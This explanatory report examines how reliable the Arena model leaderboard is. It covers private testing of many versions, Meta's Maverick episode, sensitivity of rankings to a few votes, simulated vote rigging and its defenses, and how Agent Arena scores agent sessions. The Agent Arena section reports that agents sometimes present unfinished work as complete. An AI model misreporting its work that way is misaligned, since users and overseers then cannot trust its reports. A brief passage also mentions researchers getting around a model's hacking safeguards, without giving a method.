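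In practice the versions differ, and then some of the best version's lead is real. If the true scores have a standard deviation of s points and the standard error is e, the best of 27 measured scores exceeds the average true score by about 2 × √(s² + e²). The real share of that lead is s² / (s² + e²), and the rest is luck. With a standard error of 5 points, the results are:

| Standard deviation of the versions' true scores | Best measured score, above average | Real part | Luck |
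|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 points | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 points | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| 20 points | 41 | 39 | 2 |

The more the versions differ, the more the company gains from testing many of them, and the smaller the share of that gain that is due to luck. New votes gradually remove the luck. If Arena pools a model's test votes with later ones, half the luck remains once the total number of votes has doubled. The rest of the gain lasts, but it reflects only what Arena's voters prefer, and the highest-scoring version may be the one with the longest answers.

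### An audit of the leaderboard

*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined how companies used private testing. Researchers from Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions combined several sources covering about two million battles, 243 public models and 42 developers. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, published the paper later in 2025.

To find the private models, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed a model to a company if its answers consistently named that company. They counted 27 private models from Meta, all tested shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. The startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

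These counts are approximate, because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. The researchers also couldn't see the private scores, so they could show that Meta had many versions to choose from, but not how it chose or how many points it gained.

They therefore ran a small test of their own in March 2025, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

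Most of these scores had margins of error above 20 points. Two identical models with such margins would differ by about 12 points on average, so the 17-point gap between the copies was ordinary chance variation. The 38-point gap between the larger models was about twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer one to the other.

### Who gets the data

Private testing also gives a company more of Arena's conversations. The Cohere researchers received 5.9% of the prompts when they had one version on the site and 19.4% when they had three. A company that serves its own model through an API sees every prompt sent to that model. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers often had to use public data or ask Arena for a fifth of the data from its model's battles.

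Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others'. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while Reka's highest figure was 3.3%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received a combined 29.7%.

Models that leave the site stop collecting data. The researchers found that Arena had cut the appearances of 205 of the 243 public models to nearly zero without notice, while its public code listed only 47 as retired. By their count, 80% of proprietary models had stopped appearing, compared with 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones. The unannounced removals were therefore a bigger problem than the difference between types of model.

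Removing models can also distort the ranking, because a removed model keeps a score based on an older mix of prompts. The researchers simulated four models whose strengths differed between two tasks, and gradually replaced the first task with the second. Removing one model halfway through changed the final order. The researchers chose the win rates themselves, and had one model beat another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second, so the simulation shows only that such changes are possible.

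To see how useful the data might be, the researchers gave three copies of a small Cohere model the same amount of training but varied the share of examples from Arena battles. They then tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
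|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

With 70% Arena data, the win rate rose by 112%, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. The researchers took this as a sign that training on Arena data improves results on Arena's kind of prompt without making a model better in general. But MMLU mostly tests knowledge, which a short training run on chat data is unlikely to add. The models may well have become better at other conversations, which MMLU doesn't measure.

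### Arena's reply

Arena disputed six claims in the paper and defended the way it chooses models for battles. Its strongest argument was about the size of the boost from private testing. In its simulation, testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each raised the best score by about 11 points, which matches the calculation above for equally good versions.

The paper's figures were much larger and inconsistent. Its summary of the simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while its main text gives about 50 points from 20. By the formula above, the scores would need standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points to produce those gains, but chance produces only about 5 points at 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note, says the researchers confused luck with real differences between versions. Arena considers choosing a better version legitimate, since "helping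 select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

Arena also pointed out that the two identical Aya models had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores did not differ substantially. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the paper's objection, because a company that can choose to publish the higher of two scores still benefits from chance differences.

The paper called private testing an unstated policy that favored a few companies. Arena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024. Those rules (LMSYS, 2024) allow companies to test unreleased models anonymously, but they describe the procedure for one model. Arena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every company could test multiple versions, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear.

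On favoritism, Arena said that any company could submit as many models as the site had room for, and that large labs submit more because they develop more. Since January 2025, it had tested nine unreleased models, including image models, from Cohere, the critics' company. That was two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI, so Cohere had clearly not been shut out. But Meta had 43 by the paper's count, and a smaller developer could submit unreleased models only if it knew that Arena allowed it.

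The two sides also disagreed about open models' share of the leaderboard's battles. Arena put it at 40.9% and said the paper had put it at 8.8%. The current version of the paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and, separately, 29.7% for open-weight models such as Llama. These add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure, so most of the dispute was about which models to count as open.

Arena rejected the 112% gain because Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes. The experiment does not show how far a model would rise on the real leaderboard. Most prompts are new each month, and Arena has also argued that companies can't plan for them "no matter how many variants" they test. But a company can choose its best-scoring version without knowing the prompts in advance, and it can still use old conversations to train a model on what voters like. The researchers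 found that 7.3% of the prompts they received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

Arena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. An earlier public LMArena policy gave the ten highest-scoring models a sampling weight of 3 and the best model from each of the top ten companies a weight of 1. Arena now corrects scores for how often models appear, but the companies whose models appear most still receive the most data.

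The reply largely failed to address an objection from Simon Willison, a software developer. In an early response on social media, Arena had said that it published a score only for the version a company released, so companies could not simply report their highest test result. Willison argued in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that a company could still release whichever version had scored highest. He wanted a note beside each leading model that listed how many versions its maker had tested and the other versions' scores.

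### What Arena changed

In its reply, Arena promised to mark a model "provisional" if its maker had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The mark would stay until the released model had 2,000 new votes. The "preliminary" tag that Arena introduced in September 2025 covers more models, because it applies however many versions the company tested. But Arena doesn't say how many new votes a model needs before the tag is removed, and the tag doesn't show how many versions were tested.

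Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, explicitly lets companies test multiple versions, as far as the system allows. Arena also promises a public list of retired models, which the critics had requested. A company can't stop a test of a public model once it has begun, but it can withdraw an unreleased model at any time. Arena gives the company the private results, along with conversation data to help it improve its models.

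Arena has not adopted the paper's two main recommendations, to publish every private score and to cap the number of versions a company can test, for example at three at a time. A company can therefore still test many versions and publish only the best score. Under the current policy, a test can end after 1,000 votes, when the margin of error is about 18 points. If a company tested 27 equally good versions, the best score would be too high by about the same amount on average, through luck alone. The tag on such a score means only that the score may change.

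### Llama 4 Maverick

A more obvious problem followed Meta's private testing in early 2025, when the Llama 4 Maverick model it released that April was not the one ranked under that name on the leaderboard. The ranked model was in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Meta's announcement credited its score of 1,417 to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison at first overlooked this wording and later added a correction.

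LMArena said in a statement on 8 April that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of its battles, added the public version to the site and said it was updating its policies.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the public version was in 32nd place by 12 April. The thirty-place fall may exaggerate the difference, since the article noted that the gaps between models' scores were often marginal. It also noted that an older Qwen model ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so 32nd place did not prove that Maverick was a poor model.

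The second-place score belonged to a different model from the one people could download, so more votes would not have corrected it. Meta had 27 private versions to choose from, but a company needs only one to create the same problem. It can tune that version for voters and rise in the rankings, while people who download a different version get no benefit from the tuning.

### Whether users get the ranked model

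Arena now lists a model shortly before release only if the company confirms in writing that the public version will be identical. The company must also release the model within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days. If Arena finds that the two versions differ, it removes the model until it can test the public one. This rule would cover a case like Maverick, but Arena relies on the company's word unless someone notices a difference.

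The same model can also behave differently with different system prompts, the standing instructions it receives before the user's request. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 allowed companies to choose a system prompt when Arena tested a public model. The current version omits the sentence allowing this, so it is unclear whether Arena still does. A prompt that asks for longer answers or more tables could win votes, and customers who use the model through its API wouldn't get that prompt automatically.

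The company that runs a model can matter too. In September 2025, Arena listed the copy of the image model Seedream 4 that its maker hosted separately from copies that ran on another company's platform. In August 2026, it replaced the scores of two Cosmos3 image models with scores from their maker's own service.

Even a model that matches the tested version on release day can change later. On 12 July 2026, Arena updated Claude Fable 5's scores on its code, vision, document and search leaderboards to count only votes from 1 July onward. Arena gave no reason in its changelog, but the model had returned on 1 July after a suspension of almost three weeks.

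Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company released the model on 9 June. Three days later, the US government placed export controls on it after researchers at Amazon found a way around its safeguards against misuse in hacking. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the model. Because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, it suspended the model for everyone.

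Before restoring access, Anthropic added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. If the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic warned that the classifier would block harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. From 1 July, the system called "Claude Fable 5" therefore passed more of its work to Opus 4.8. This is the most likely reason for Arena's decision, since voters in June had judged a different system.

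The size of the effect depends on how often the older model answers requests. If it answered a tenth of them and scored 50 points lower, the combined score would fall by about 5 points. Arena's notice did not cover Text Arena, where the score may still include votes from June.

Even before the suspension, the name Fable 5 didn't always identify the model that produced an answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reported that several independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, every prompt went to Opus 4.8, so a score there would have measured the older model.

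Anthropic changed the system again in August, when it refined a biology classifier that it had deliberately made very broad at launch (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Arena's changelog shows no second cut-off for Fable 5's votes. Small changes like this are probably too frequent for Arena to restart the count each time, so a hosted model's score is an average over somewhat different systems.

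### Tuning as a competition

When a high rank brings publicity and customers, a company may feel it has to tune for the leaderboard because its rivals do. Suppose two companies have equally good models, and tuning for Arena's voters would add 30 points to either. If only one company tunes, its model wins 54% of battles between the two models. If both tune, the models are level again, and each company has spent effort it could have used to improve its model in other ways. Neither company gains by stopping alone, because its model would then fall 30 points behind the other.

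Fleisig and colleagues cite recent formal work on this problem, including a paper by Chen and colleagues (not the Chen team that studied voters' rising standards). The paper models leaderboards as a game in which developers decide how much to invest in training for a particular test. It also analyzes a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the evaluator gives every model the same kind of preparation before comparing them. This reduces the advantage of private preparation.

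This remedy suits a fixed test of downloadable models better than Arena. The evaluator must train each model, which is impossible for a proprietary model unless its maker cooperates. The result would also describe a specially trained version of the model, while most readers want to know about the version they can use.

Companies can also compete by entering more models. Fleisig and colleagues cite work by Hays and colleagues on developers that submit near-copies of their own model. Fleisig's group also tested a broader strategy that uses a third model to change the order of two others. To help model A overtake model B, someone adds copies of a model that usually loses to A but beats B.

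Using a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models, Fleisig and colleagues added ten copies of whichever model would most improve each target model's rank. Most targets rose between one and seven places, but one rose from 19th to 4th. The ten copies made up 15% of the enlarged leaderboard. They would make up only about 2% of Text Arena, which had 422 models in November 2026, so the strategy should have a smaller effect there. It would also be hard to carry out, because Arena decides which models to list and the best model to copy may belong to a rival.

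## How few votes can change a ranking

Even without private testing or tuning, a model's place on the leaderboard can depend on a few ordinary votes. The ± margin beside an Arena score measures sampling error, the chance variation in which votes came in, but not how much the ranking depends on particular votes.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested how removing votes affects the ranking in a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes. When they removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575, the top model kept its place in 77 of 100 trials. When they chose which votes to remove, removing two (about 0.003% of the total) was enough to make the top two models swap places. Both models were preview versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.

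### Finding the votes that matter most

Nobody could find the few votes that can change a ranking by trying every combination, because there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to pick 57 votes from 57,000, according to MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026). Huang and colleagues instead estimated each vote's influence from one calculation of the scores.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each side a probability p of winning each battle. If the other models' strengths stay fixed, removing one vote changes a model's strength by roughly

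(p − result) / (sum of p × (1 − p) over all the model's battles)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Surprising results therefore matter most. Removing a loss raises a model's strength by 0.8 divided by the sum if the model had an 80% chance of winning, but only by 0.5 divided by the sum if the battle was even. The sum grows with the number of battles, so each vote matters less for a model with many votes.

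The researchers sorted the votes by their estimated effect on the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential ones and recalculated all the scores. Recalculating shows whether the ranking actually changes, so the method gives no false positives, but it can miss votes that matter only in combination. Checking about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

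In both of the deciding Chatbot Arena votes, a version of GPT-4 lost to a much weaker open model. One user had asked how to package Python code, and the other had asked for ideas for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. The researchers had a newer model, GPT-5.1, compare the answers, and it rated GPT-4's clearly better both times. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that such voters may have "mis-clicked or weren't paying attention".

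The voters whose votes are removed may have meant what they chose. A model with an 80% chance of winning each battle should still lose about one in five, and removing only its most surprising losses will always help it. The method picks out upsets whether or not the voter had a good reason.

### Why close scores are easy to reverse

The formula shows that the two GPT-4 versions must have been very close. For a model with 2,000 battles against typical opponents, removing one surprising loss adds about a third of a point to its arena score. Removing two could erase a lead of less than one point, and a model with a lead that small is expected to beat the other about 50.1% of the time. The swap is therefore better evidence that the models were tied than that the votes were bad.

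Changing the leader took more votes when the gap to the next model was wider. Huang and colleagues had to remove 38 votes after leaving out every battle involving the second-placed model, and 63 after also leaving out the models in third to fifth place. A few results can also change a ranking in sport, where results don't depend on anyone's taste. In a set of 109,892 basketball games between 50 NBA teams, removing 17 games changed the top team.

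A ranking can look more fragile than it is when the votes removed to change it are given as a percentage of all votes on the leaderboard. Every vote that the researchers removed from Chatbot Arena to change a place involved at least one of the two models that swapped, so it is better to compare the number removed with the number of votes on those two models.

In November 2026, the leader on Text Arena was 33 points ahead of thirteenth place. By a rough calculation, erasing that lead would mean removing about 400 of the leader's wins. That is only 0.004% of the 9.2 million votes on the site, but nearly a tenth of the leader's 4,273 votes. The two-vote result does not mean that a handful of votes could close a gap this large.

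Lower places can be even less secure than first place, because scores there are often closer together. In the Chatbot Arena data, removing a single vote changed which models were in the top ten, and removing a different one could change the top twenty.

Huang and colleagues also tested rankings based on confidence intervals, in which several models can share first place. Changing these rankings usually, but not always, took more votes.

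| Dataset | Votes | Removed to change the top model | Removed to change which models share first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 92 (2.74%) |

Search Arena is the exception, probably because it can take fewer votes to create a tie for first place than to replace the leader.

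### Why MT-bench was sturdier

MT-bench is a set of 80 questions written to separate models by skills such as mathematics, reasoning and writing. Its human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that these expert judges and careful questions explain why it took 92 votes to change the top model.

The number of models also affects the comparison. MT-bench covered only six models, so the average model took part in a third of the battles, and 92 votes are about 8% of that model's total. Chatbot Arena's data covered 64 models, and two votes are about 0.1% of the average model's total. By this measure, MT-bench is about 74 times as robust as Chatbot Arena, compared with nearly 800 times when the percentages are calculated from all votes.

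When an AI model judged the MT-bench answers, changing the top model still took 40 of 2,400 votes (1.67%), so expert judges can't be the whole explanation either. The questions and the choice of models probably mattered too, since both affect how far apart the scores are.

### Reversing and adding votes

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi extended the test to reversed and added votes in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (May 2026). They used five sets of AI comparisons and two of sports results. The table shows the fewest changes they found that would put a different competitor first, with changes limited to 5% of the data.

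| Dataset | Removed | Reversed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena | 50 | 25 | None found |
| WebDev Arena | 179 | 12 | None found |
| MT-bench | 92 | 46 | None found |
| NBA basketball | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| ATP tennis | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Reversing a vote usually has about twice the effect of removing it, because one model loses a win and the other gains one. Some of the counts for removed votes are higher than those of Huang and colleagues, who needed to remove only 2 votes to change the ranking on Chatbot Arena and 18 on WebDev Arena. Neither method is guaranteed to find the smallest possible number, so a high count doesn't prove that a ranking takes many votes to change.

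Oyarhoseini and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to overtake the other by enough that their confidence intervals didn't overlap. On average, this took about 13 times as many changes. To swap 12th and 13th place on WebDev Arena, they had to remove 3 votes under the ordinary test and 342 under the stricter one. Confidence intervals don't rule out sensitivity to particular votes, but a model's place is much harder to change when its interval doesn't overlap with its neighbors' intervals.

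The overall ranking was much more stable than any single model's position. After the researchers reversed 30 carefully chosen Chatbot Arena votes, the new ranking had a correlation of about 0.985 with the old one, which on the measure they used means that fewer than 1% of model pairs changed order. They still consider even this small shift a weakness, because random changes had almost no effect.

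Removing a whole model had a larger effect. Deleting the most influential model in the Chatbot Arena data, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, changed the rank of 28 models, one by ten places. Arena's choice of which models to retire can therefore affect the ranking more than a few careless votes.

### Deliberate manipulation

If a few votes can decide a model's place, someone might cast dishonest votes to change it. Two 2025 studies simulated this with about 1.7 million past votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* found that hundreds of dishonest votes could raise a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that moving a model one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. Moving the second-placed model to first took about 700, but the simulated attacker had to submit about 45,000 prompts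 to cast them, because any one model appears in few battles.

Fleisig and colleagues added copies of other models, and also tried dishonest votes and specially chosen prompts on the same 55 models. In the last two tests, they changed or added up to about 10,000 votes, roughly 10% of the total.

| Kind of manipulation | Largest gain for any model |
|---|---|
| Dishonest votes | 20 places |
| Prompts chosen to favor a model | 15 places |
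| Extra models entered to help another | 15 places |
| Chosen prompts and extra models together | 45 places |

Even when chosen prompts and extra models were used together, only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places. A rise of two or three places was easier, taking fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes. Models just below a cluster of similar scores were among the easiest to move, because a small change in score can reorder models that are close together. This is also why removing a few votes can reverse a close pair.

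It is uncertain how far these results apply to today's Text Arena. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of changes needed grew roughly in proportion to the data, although they tested this only up to twice the original size. On that basis, the 10% they altered would correspond to more than 900,000 votes on Text Arena. But the 2025 simulations used about 17 times as much data and still changed models' ranks by adding only hundreds or a few thousand votes. The number of votes on the models involved is probably a better guide to how many votes are needed than the total on the leaderboard.

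All three studies worked with past votes, and none documents dishonest voting on the live site. In a note published with the January 2025 study, Chatbot Arena said it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. The note is almost two years old and could cover only attempts the team had noticed. A suspicious vote isn't proof of fraud, because a slip, an unusual preference and a dishonest choice can look the same in the data.

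Bradley–Terry rankings resemble the Borda count, which the Pacific nation of Kiribati has used for some elections. Fleisig and colleagues cite research showing that people there have voted tactically and nominated extra candidates to help others win.

### Defenses and their costs

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that manipulating a leaderboard with no protection would cost only about $440. The defenses it proposes aim to raise that price, since it accepts that nothing can completely stop a manipulator with enough money. Chatbot Arena already had bot detection, limits on how often people could use it and a system for spotting malicious users when the weakness was reported in August 2024. By the time the paper was published, Chatbot Arena was adding logins and further checks that a visitor was human.

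Arena has since tightened its filters. Its filter for anomalous voters, added in September 2025, may catch some dishonest voters as well as careless ones. In January 2026, Arena began checking more consistently for answers that reveal a model's identity, and started removing duplicate votes from its text-to-image and video rankings. It said the rankings changed only slightly. In its video arena, other members of its Discord community used to be able to vote on the results of a prompt, but now only the person who wrote it can. In its notices about the two filters, Arena doesn't say how many votes they remove.

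In the 2025 study's simulations, a statistical test caught careless manipulation but missed manipulative votes that resembled ordinary ones. Adding random noise to the published scores made manipulation easier to detect but made the ranking less accurate for everyone else. Requiring a login makes it harder to use many accounts, but it may change who votes and what they ask.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for voters whose choices consistently help one model and preventing companies from submitting many similar models at once. To limit the effect of chosen prompts, a leaderboard could group prompts and weight each group equally, much as LMArena once did with occupational fields.

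They also tested a change to the ranking formula that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. A win by the top model gets a weight of 1, a win by the second 1/2, a win by the third 1/3, and so on. The best version blended these weights with equal ones. With this version, the largest gain from entering extra models fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. It also reversed the order of about 3% of model pairs when nobody was cheating.

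Other proposals would help even if every voter were honest. Huang and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are, removing prompts that reveal little about the models, and having reviewers check some answers. Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest that a leaderboard could collect more votes or delay an update when a model's rank depends on very few votes. Arena could check for this using the votes it already has.

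## Whether rank tracks frontier capability

A high Text Arena rank is a sign of frontier capability only if three conditions hold. Users must ask for things that the best models do well and slightly weaker ones do not. Voters must be able to tell which answer is better. Models that win in chat must also do well at other work, such as building software or analyzing data.

### Agreement over large gaps

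The best argument that rank tracks frontier capability is that arena scores broadly agree with scored tests. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of which AI models academic papers evaluate, compared arena scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index for 53 models, using data from April 2026. The correlation was 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 0.96. The correlation between the models' rankings on the two scales was 0.92. Before running the comparison, the researchers had decided to discuss whether the scales had diverged if the correlation was below 0.80.

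The two measures come from very different data. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* draws on tests of coding, mathematics, multi-step work, knowledge and writing. Epoch uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. In its simplest form, the formula is

P(model passes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a test in place of the second model. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

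If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.93 means two models picked at random are in the same order on both scales about 88% of the time. A model near the top of Text Arena is therefore very likely more capable than one in 200th place.

The scales agree less on similar models, because the models' real differences are smaller while the mismatch between the scales may be just as large. The table shows how far a correlation of 0.93 would fall if the mismatch stayed the same.

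| Spread of capability, compared with all 53 models | Correlation | Pairs in the same order on both scales |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.93 | 88% |
| Half | 0.79 | 79% |
| A quarter | 0.55 | 68% |
| A tenth | 0.25 | 58% |

Part of the overall agreement also arises because newer models are better at almost everything, and any two measures that improve from year to year will correlate. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of which tasks AI models prefer, compared the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with six other measures across 20 models. The arena score had the lowest rank correlation with the index, at 0.75. Another of the six measures was release date, which therefore tracked a model's place on the index at least as well as the arena score did.

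Scored measures agree with each other more closely. In the same study, the index had a correlation of 0.97 with GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.97 between Epoch's index and a measure built from a different set of tests, across 118 model versions.

### The leading models in November 2026

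In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied for first on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) also ranked them first and second on that index, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Text Arena had a different order. In IT之家's table for the week ending 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 and Fable 5.2 at "Max" effort was seventh with 1,503 ±9. Fable 5.2 had 5,216 votes, well above the 1,000 that Arena requires. It was level with Claude Opus 4.6 at "High" effort, a model from February with 84,188 votes. Given the margins of error, neither model would be expected to win more than about 51% of battles against the other.

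A rough conversion shows how surprising this is. *Frontier Lag* found that the typical academic paper tests a model about 10.5 index points behind the frontier, or 94 points behind on the arena scale, so one index point corresponds to about nine arena points. It also found that the best index score had been rising by about 12.5 points a year. If that pace continued and Opus 4.6 was close to the frontier in February, Fable 5.2 should lead Opus 4.6 by about 85 arena points and win 62% of their battles.

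GPT-6.2 Astra's rank is harder to determine. OpenAI's best entry in Arena's text table of 18 November was 23rd, with a score of 1,485 ±4, but that entry can't be GPT-6.2 Astra. It had almost 44,000 votes, far too many for a model released that week, and no entry in the table had GPT-6.2 Astra's price. Four days later, GPT-6.2 Astra was still outside the top ten, and Arena may not yet have listed it.

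The November Text Arena ranking does count as evidence about the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, which had joined the leaderboard in September. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model led Epoch's index when it came out, with 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On Text Arena in November, Fable 5.1 was seventh and GPT-6 Astra was 23rd at best.

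Effort settings may explain some of these differences. For each test, Epoch's index uses a model's best result at any setting, while Arena ranks each setting it tests as a separate entry.

### The same models on other Arena leaderboards

The top model also differs between Arena's own leaderboards. The next table shows rankings from IT之家's digest for the same week, with the effort setting in brackets.

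| Model | Text Arena | WebDev | Agent Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7th (Max) | 1st (xHigh) | 1st (Max) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5th (High) | 2nd (Max) | 2nd (Max) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd (High) | 6th (High) | 3rd (High) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Outside the top ten | 5th (Max) | 7th (Max) |

All four models had more than 1,900 votes on WebDev, enough for Arena to list them. The settings sometimes differ, which makes the Claude comparisons less exact.

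The margins of error are too small to explain the largest change. On Text Arena, Gemini 4 Carbon was 24 points ahead of Fable 5.2, with a margin of about 13 points on the difference. On WebDev, Carbon was fourth, 55 points behind Fable, with a margin of about 22. Carbon should therefore win 53% of its battles against Fable in chat and 42% in web programming.

WebDev also separates models that are almost level in chat. Six Anthropic models, from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.2, were within five points of each other on Text Arena. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was two points behind Fable 5.2 there but outside the top ten on WebDev, where tenth place was 81 points below Fable 5.2.

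### How Agent Arena scores a session

Agent Arena is the most direct test of whether success in chat carries over to longer work. Users hand a whole job to an agent, a model that can run commands, search the web and create files. In one week around the launch in June 2026, Arena counted 160,480 tasks. Writing or debugging code made up 26% of them, and research, planning, documents and images were also common. Sessions averaged about 16 tool calls.

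Arena assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens, rather than having users compare two answers. At launch, it combined five signals, two of which it redefined in the autumn.

| Signal at launch | What Arena recorded | Change in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user finally approved or disapproved of the work | |
| Praise vs. complaint | Whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints | |
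| Steerability | Whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it | Every reply that Arena can judge now counts |
| Bash recovery | How many attempts the agent needed after a failed command | Arena now counts failures per command |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist | |

For each signal, Arena calculates a model's average result and subtracts the average across all models, with each model counting equally. Suppose three models succeed in 60%, 50% and 40% of their sessions. The average is 50%, so their effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. Because the assignment is random, a model can't do better by attracting easier jobs. Arena then averages the signals into one figure, called "net improvement", and gives recent sessions more weight.

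This method avoids one weakness of Bradley–Terry rankings, in which a new competitor's battles can reverse the order of two other models. If a fourth model succeeded in 70% of sessions, the average would rise to 55% and the other three models would each lose five points, so their order would stay the same.

In Agent Arena's November table, Fable 5.2 had a net improvement of 27.4% ±3.0, well ahead of Opus 5.5 at 19.1%, Gemini 4 Neon at 18.3% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 13.9%. Fable also ranks first on the capability indexes, and its Agent Arena lead fits that ranking much better than its seventh place in chat does.

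Two changes to the signals make that agreement somewhat less impressive. According to Arena's changelog, the old steerability score gave a model no credit for avoiding mistakes, and a model that made more of them had more chances to pass. Arena changed the rule on 30 September, noting that the old score did not reflect an advantage of the newest frontier models. On 12 October, it replaced bash recovery with bash reliability, and many models' results shifted. It made this change because the old measure excluded sessions without errors and sometimes misidentified which commands had failed.

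Both changes are sensible, but Arena made the first partly because the score didn't match what it already believed about the leading models. The new ranking is therefore not fully independent evidence that those models are better. Arena published another update on 18 November with new signals and definitions, so its June and November results measure somewhat different things.

Agent Arena also depends on users' judgment. Three of its five original signals came from users' reactions, and the other two, about commands and tools, came from the agent's own actions. Arena found that agents occasionally present unfinished work as complete, a failure that its separate Alignment Index now tracks. A user who doesn't notice this may still click "approve".

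### Too few hard tasks in chat

One explanation for the disagreement at the top is that ordinary chat prompts no longer separate the best models. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommended Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks but judged that for most purposes it would not be noticeably better than Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also presents the model as a tool for the hardest technical problems. One example, a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, took 30 hours, and few people would submit such a task to a website that compares chat answers.

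Suppose one model wins 80% of its battles against another on prompts that only a very good model handles well, and the two are equal on everything else. If most prompts are easy, this large advantage almost disappears from the overall win rate.

| Share of prompts that separate the models | Stronger model's overall win rate | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 241 points |
| 33%, about the share in Arena's "hard" category | 60% | 70 points |
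| 5.5%, the share in its expert category | 52% | 11 points |

An 11-point gap is close to the margin of error for a new model, which could explain why Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6 have the same score. If many "hard" prompts are now easy for both models, the share of prompts that separates them may be closer to 5.5% than to a third.

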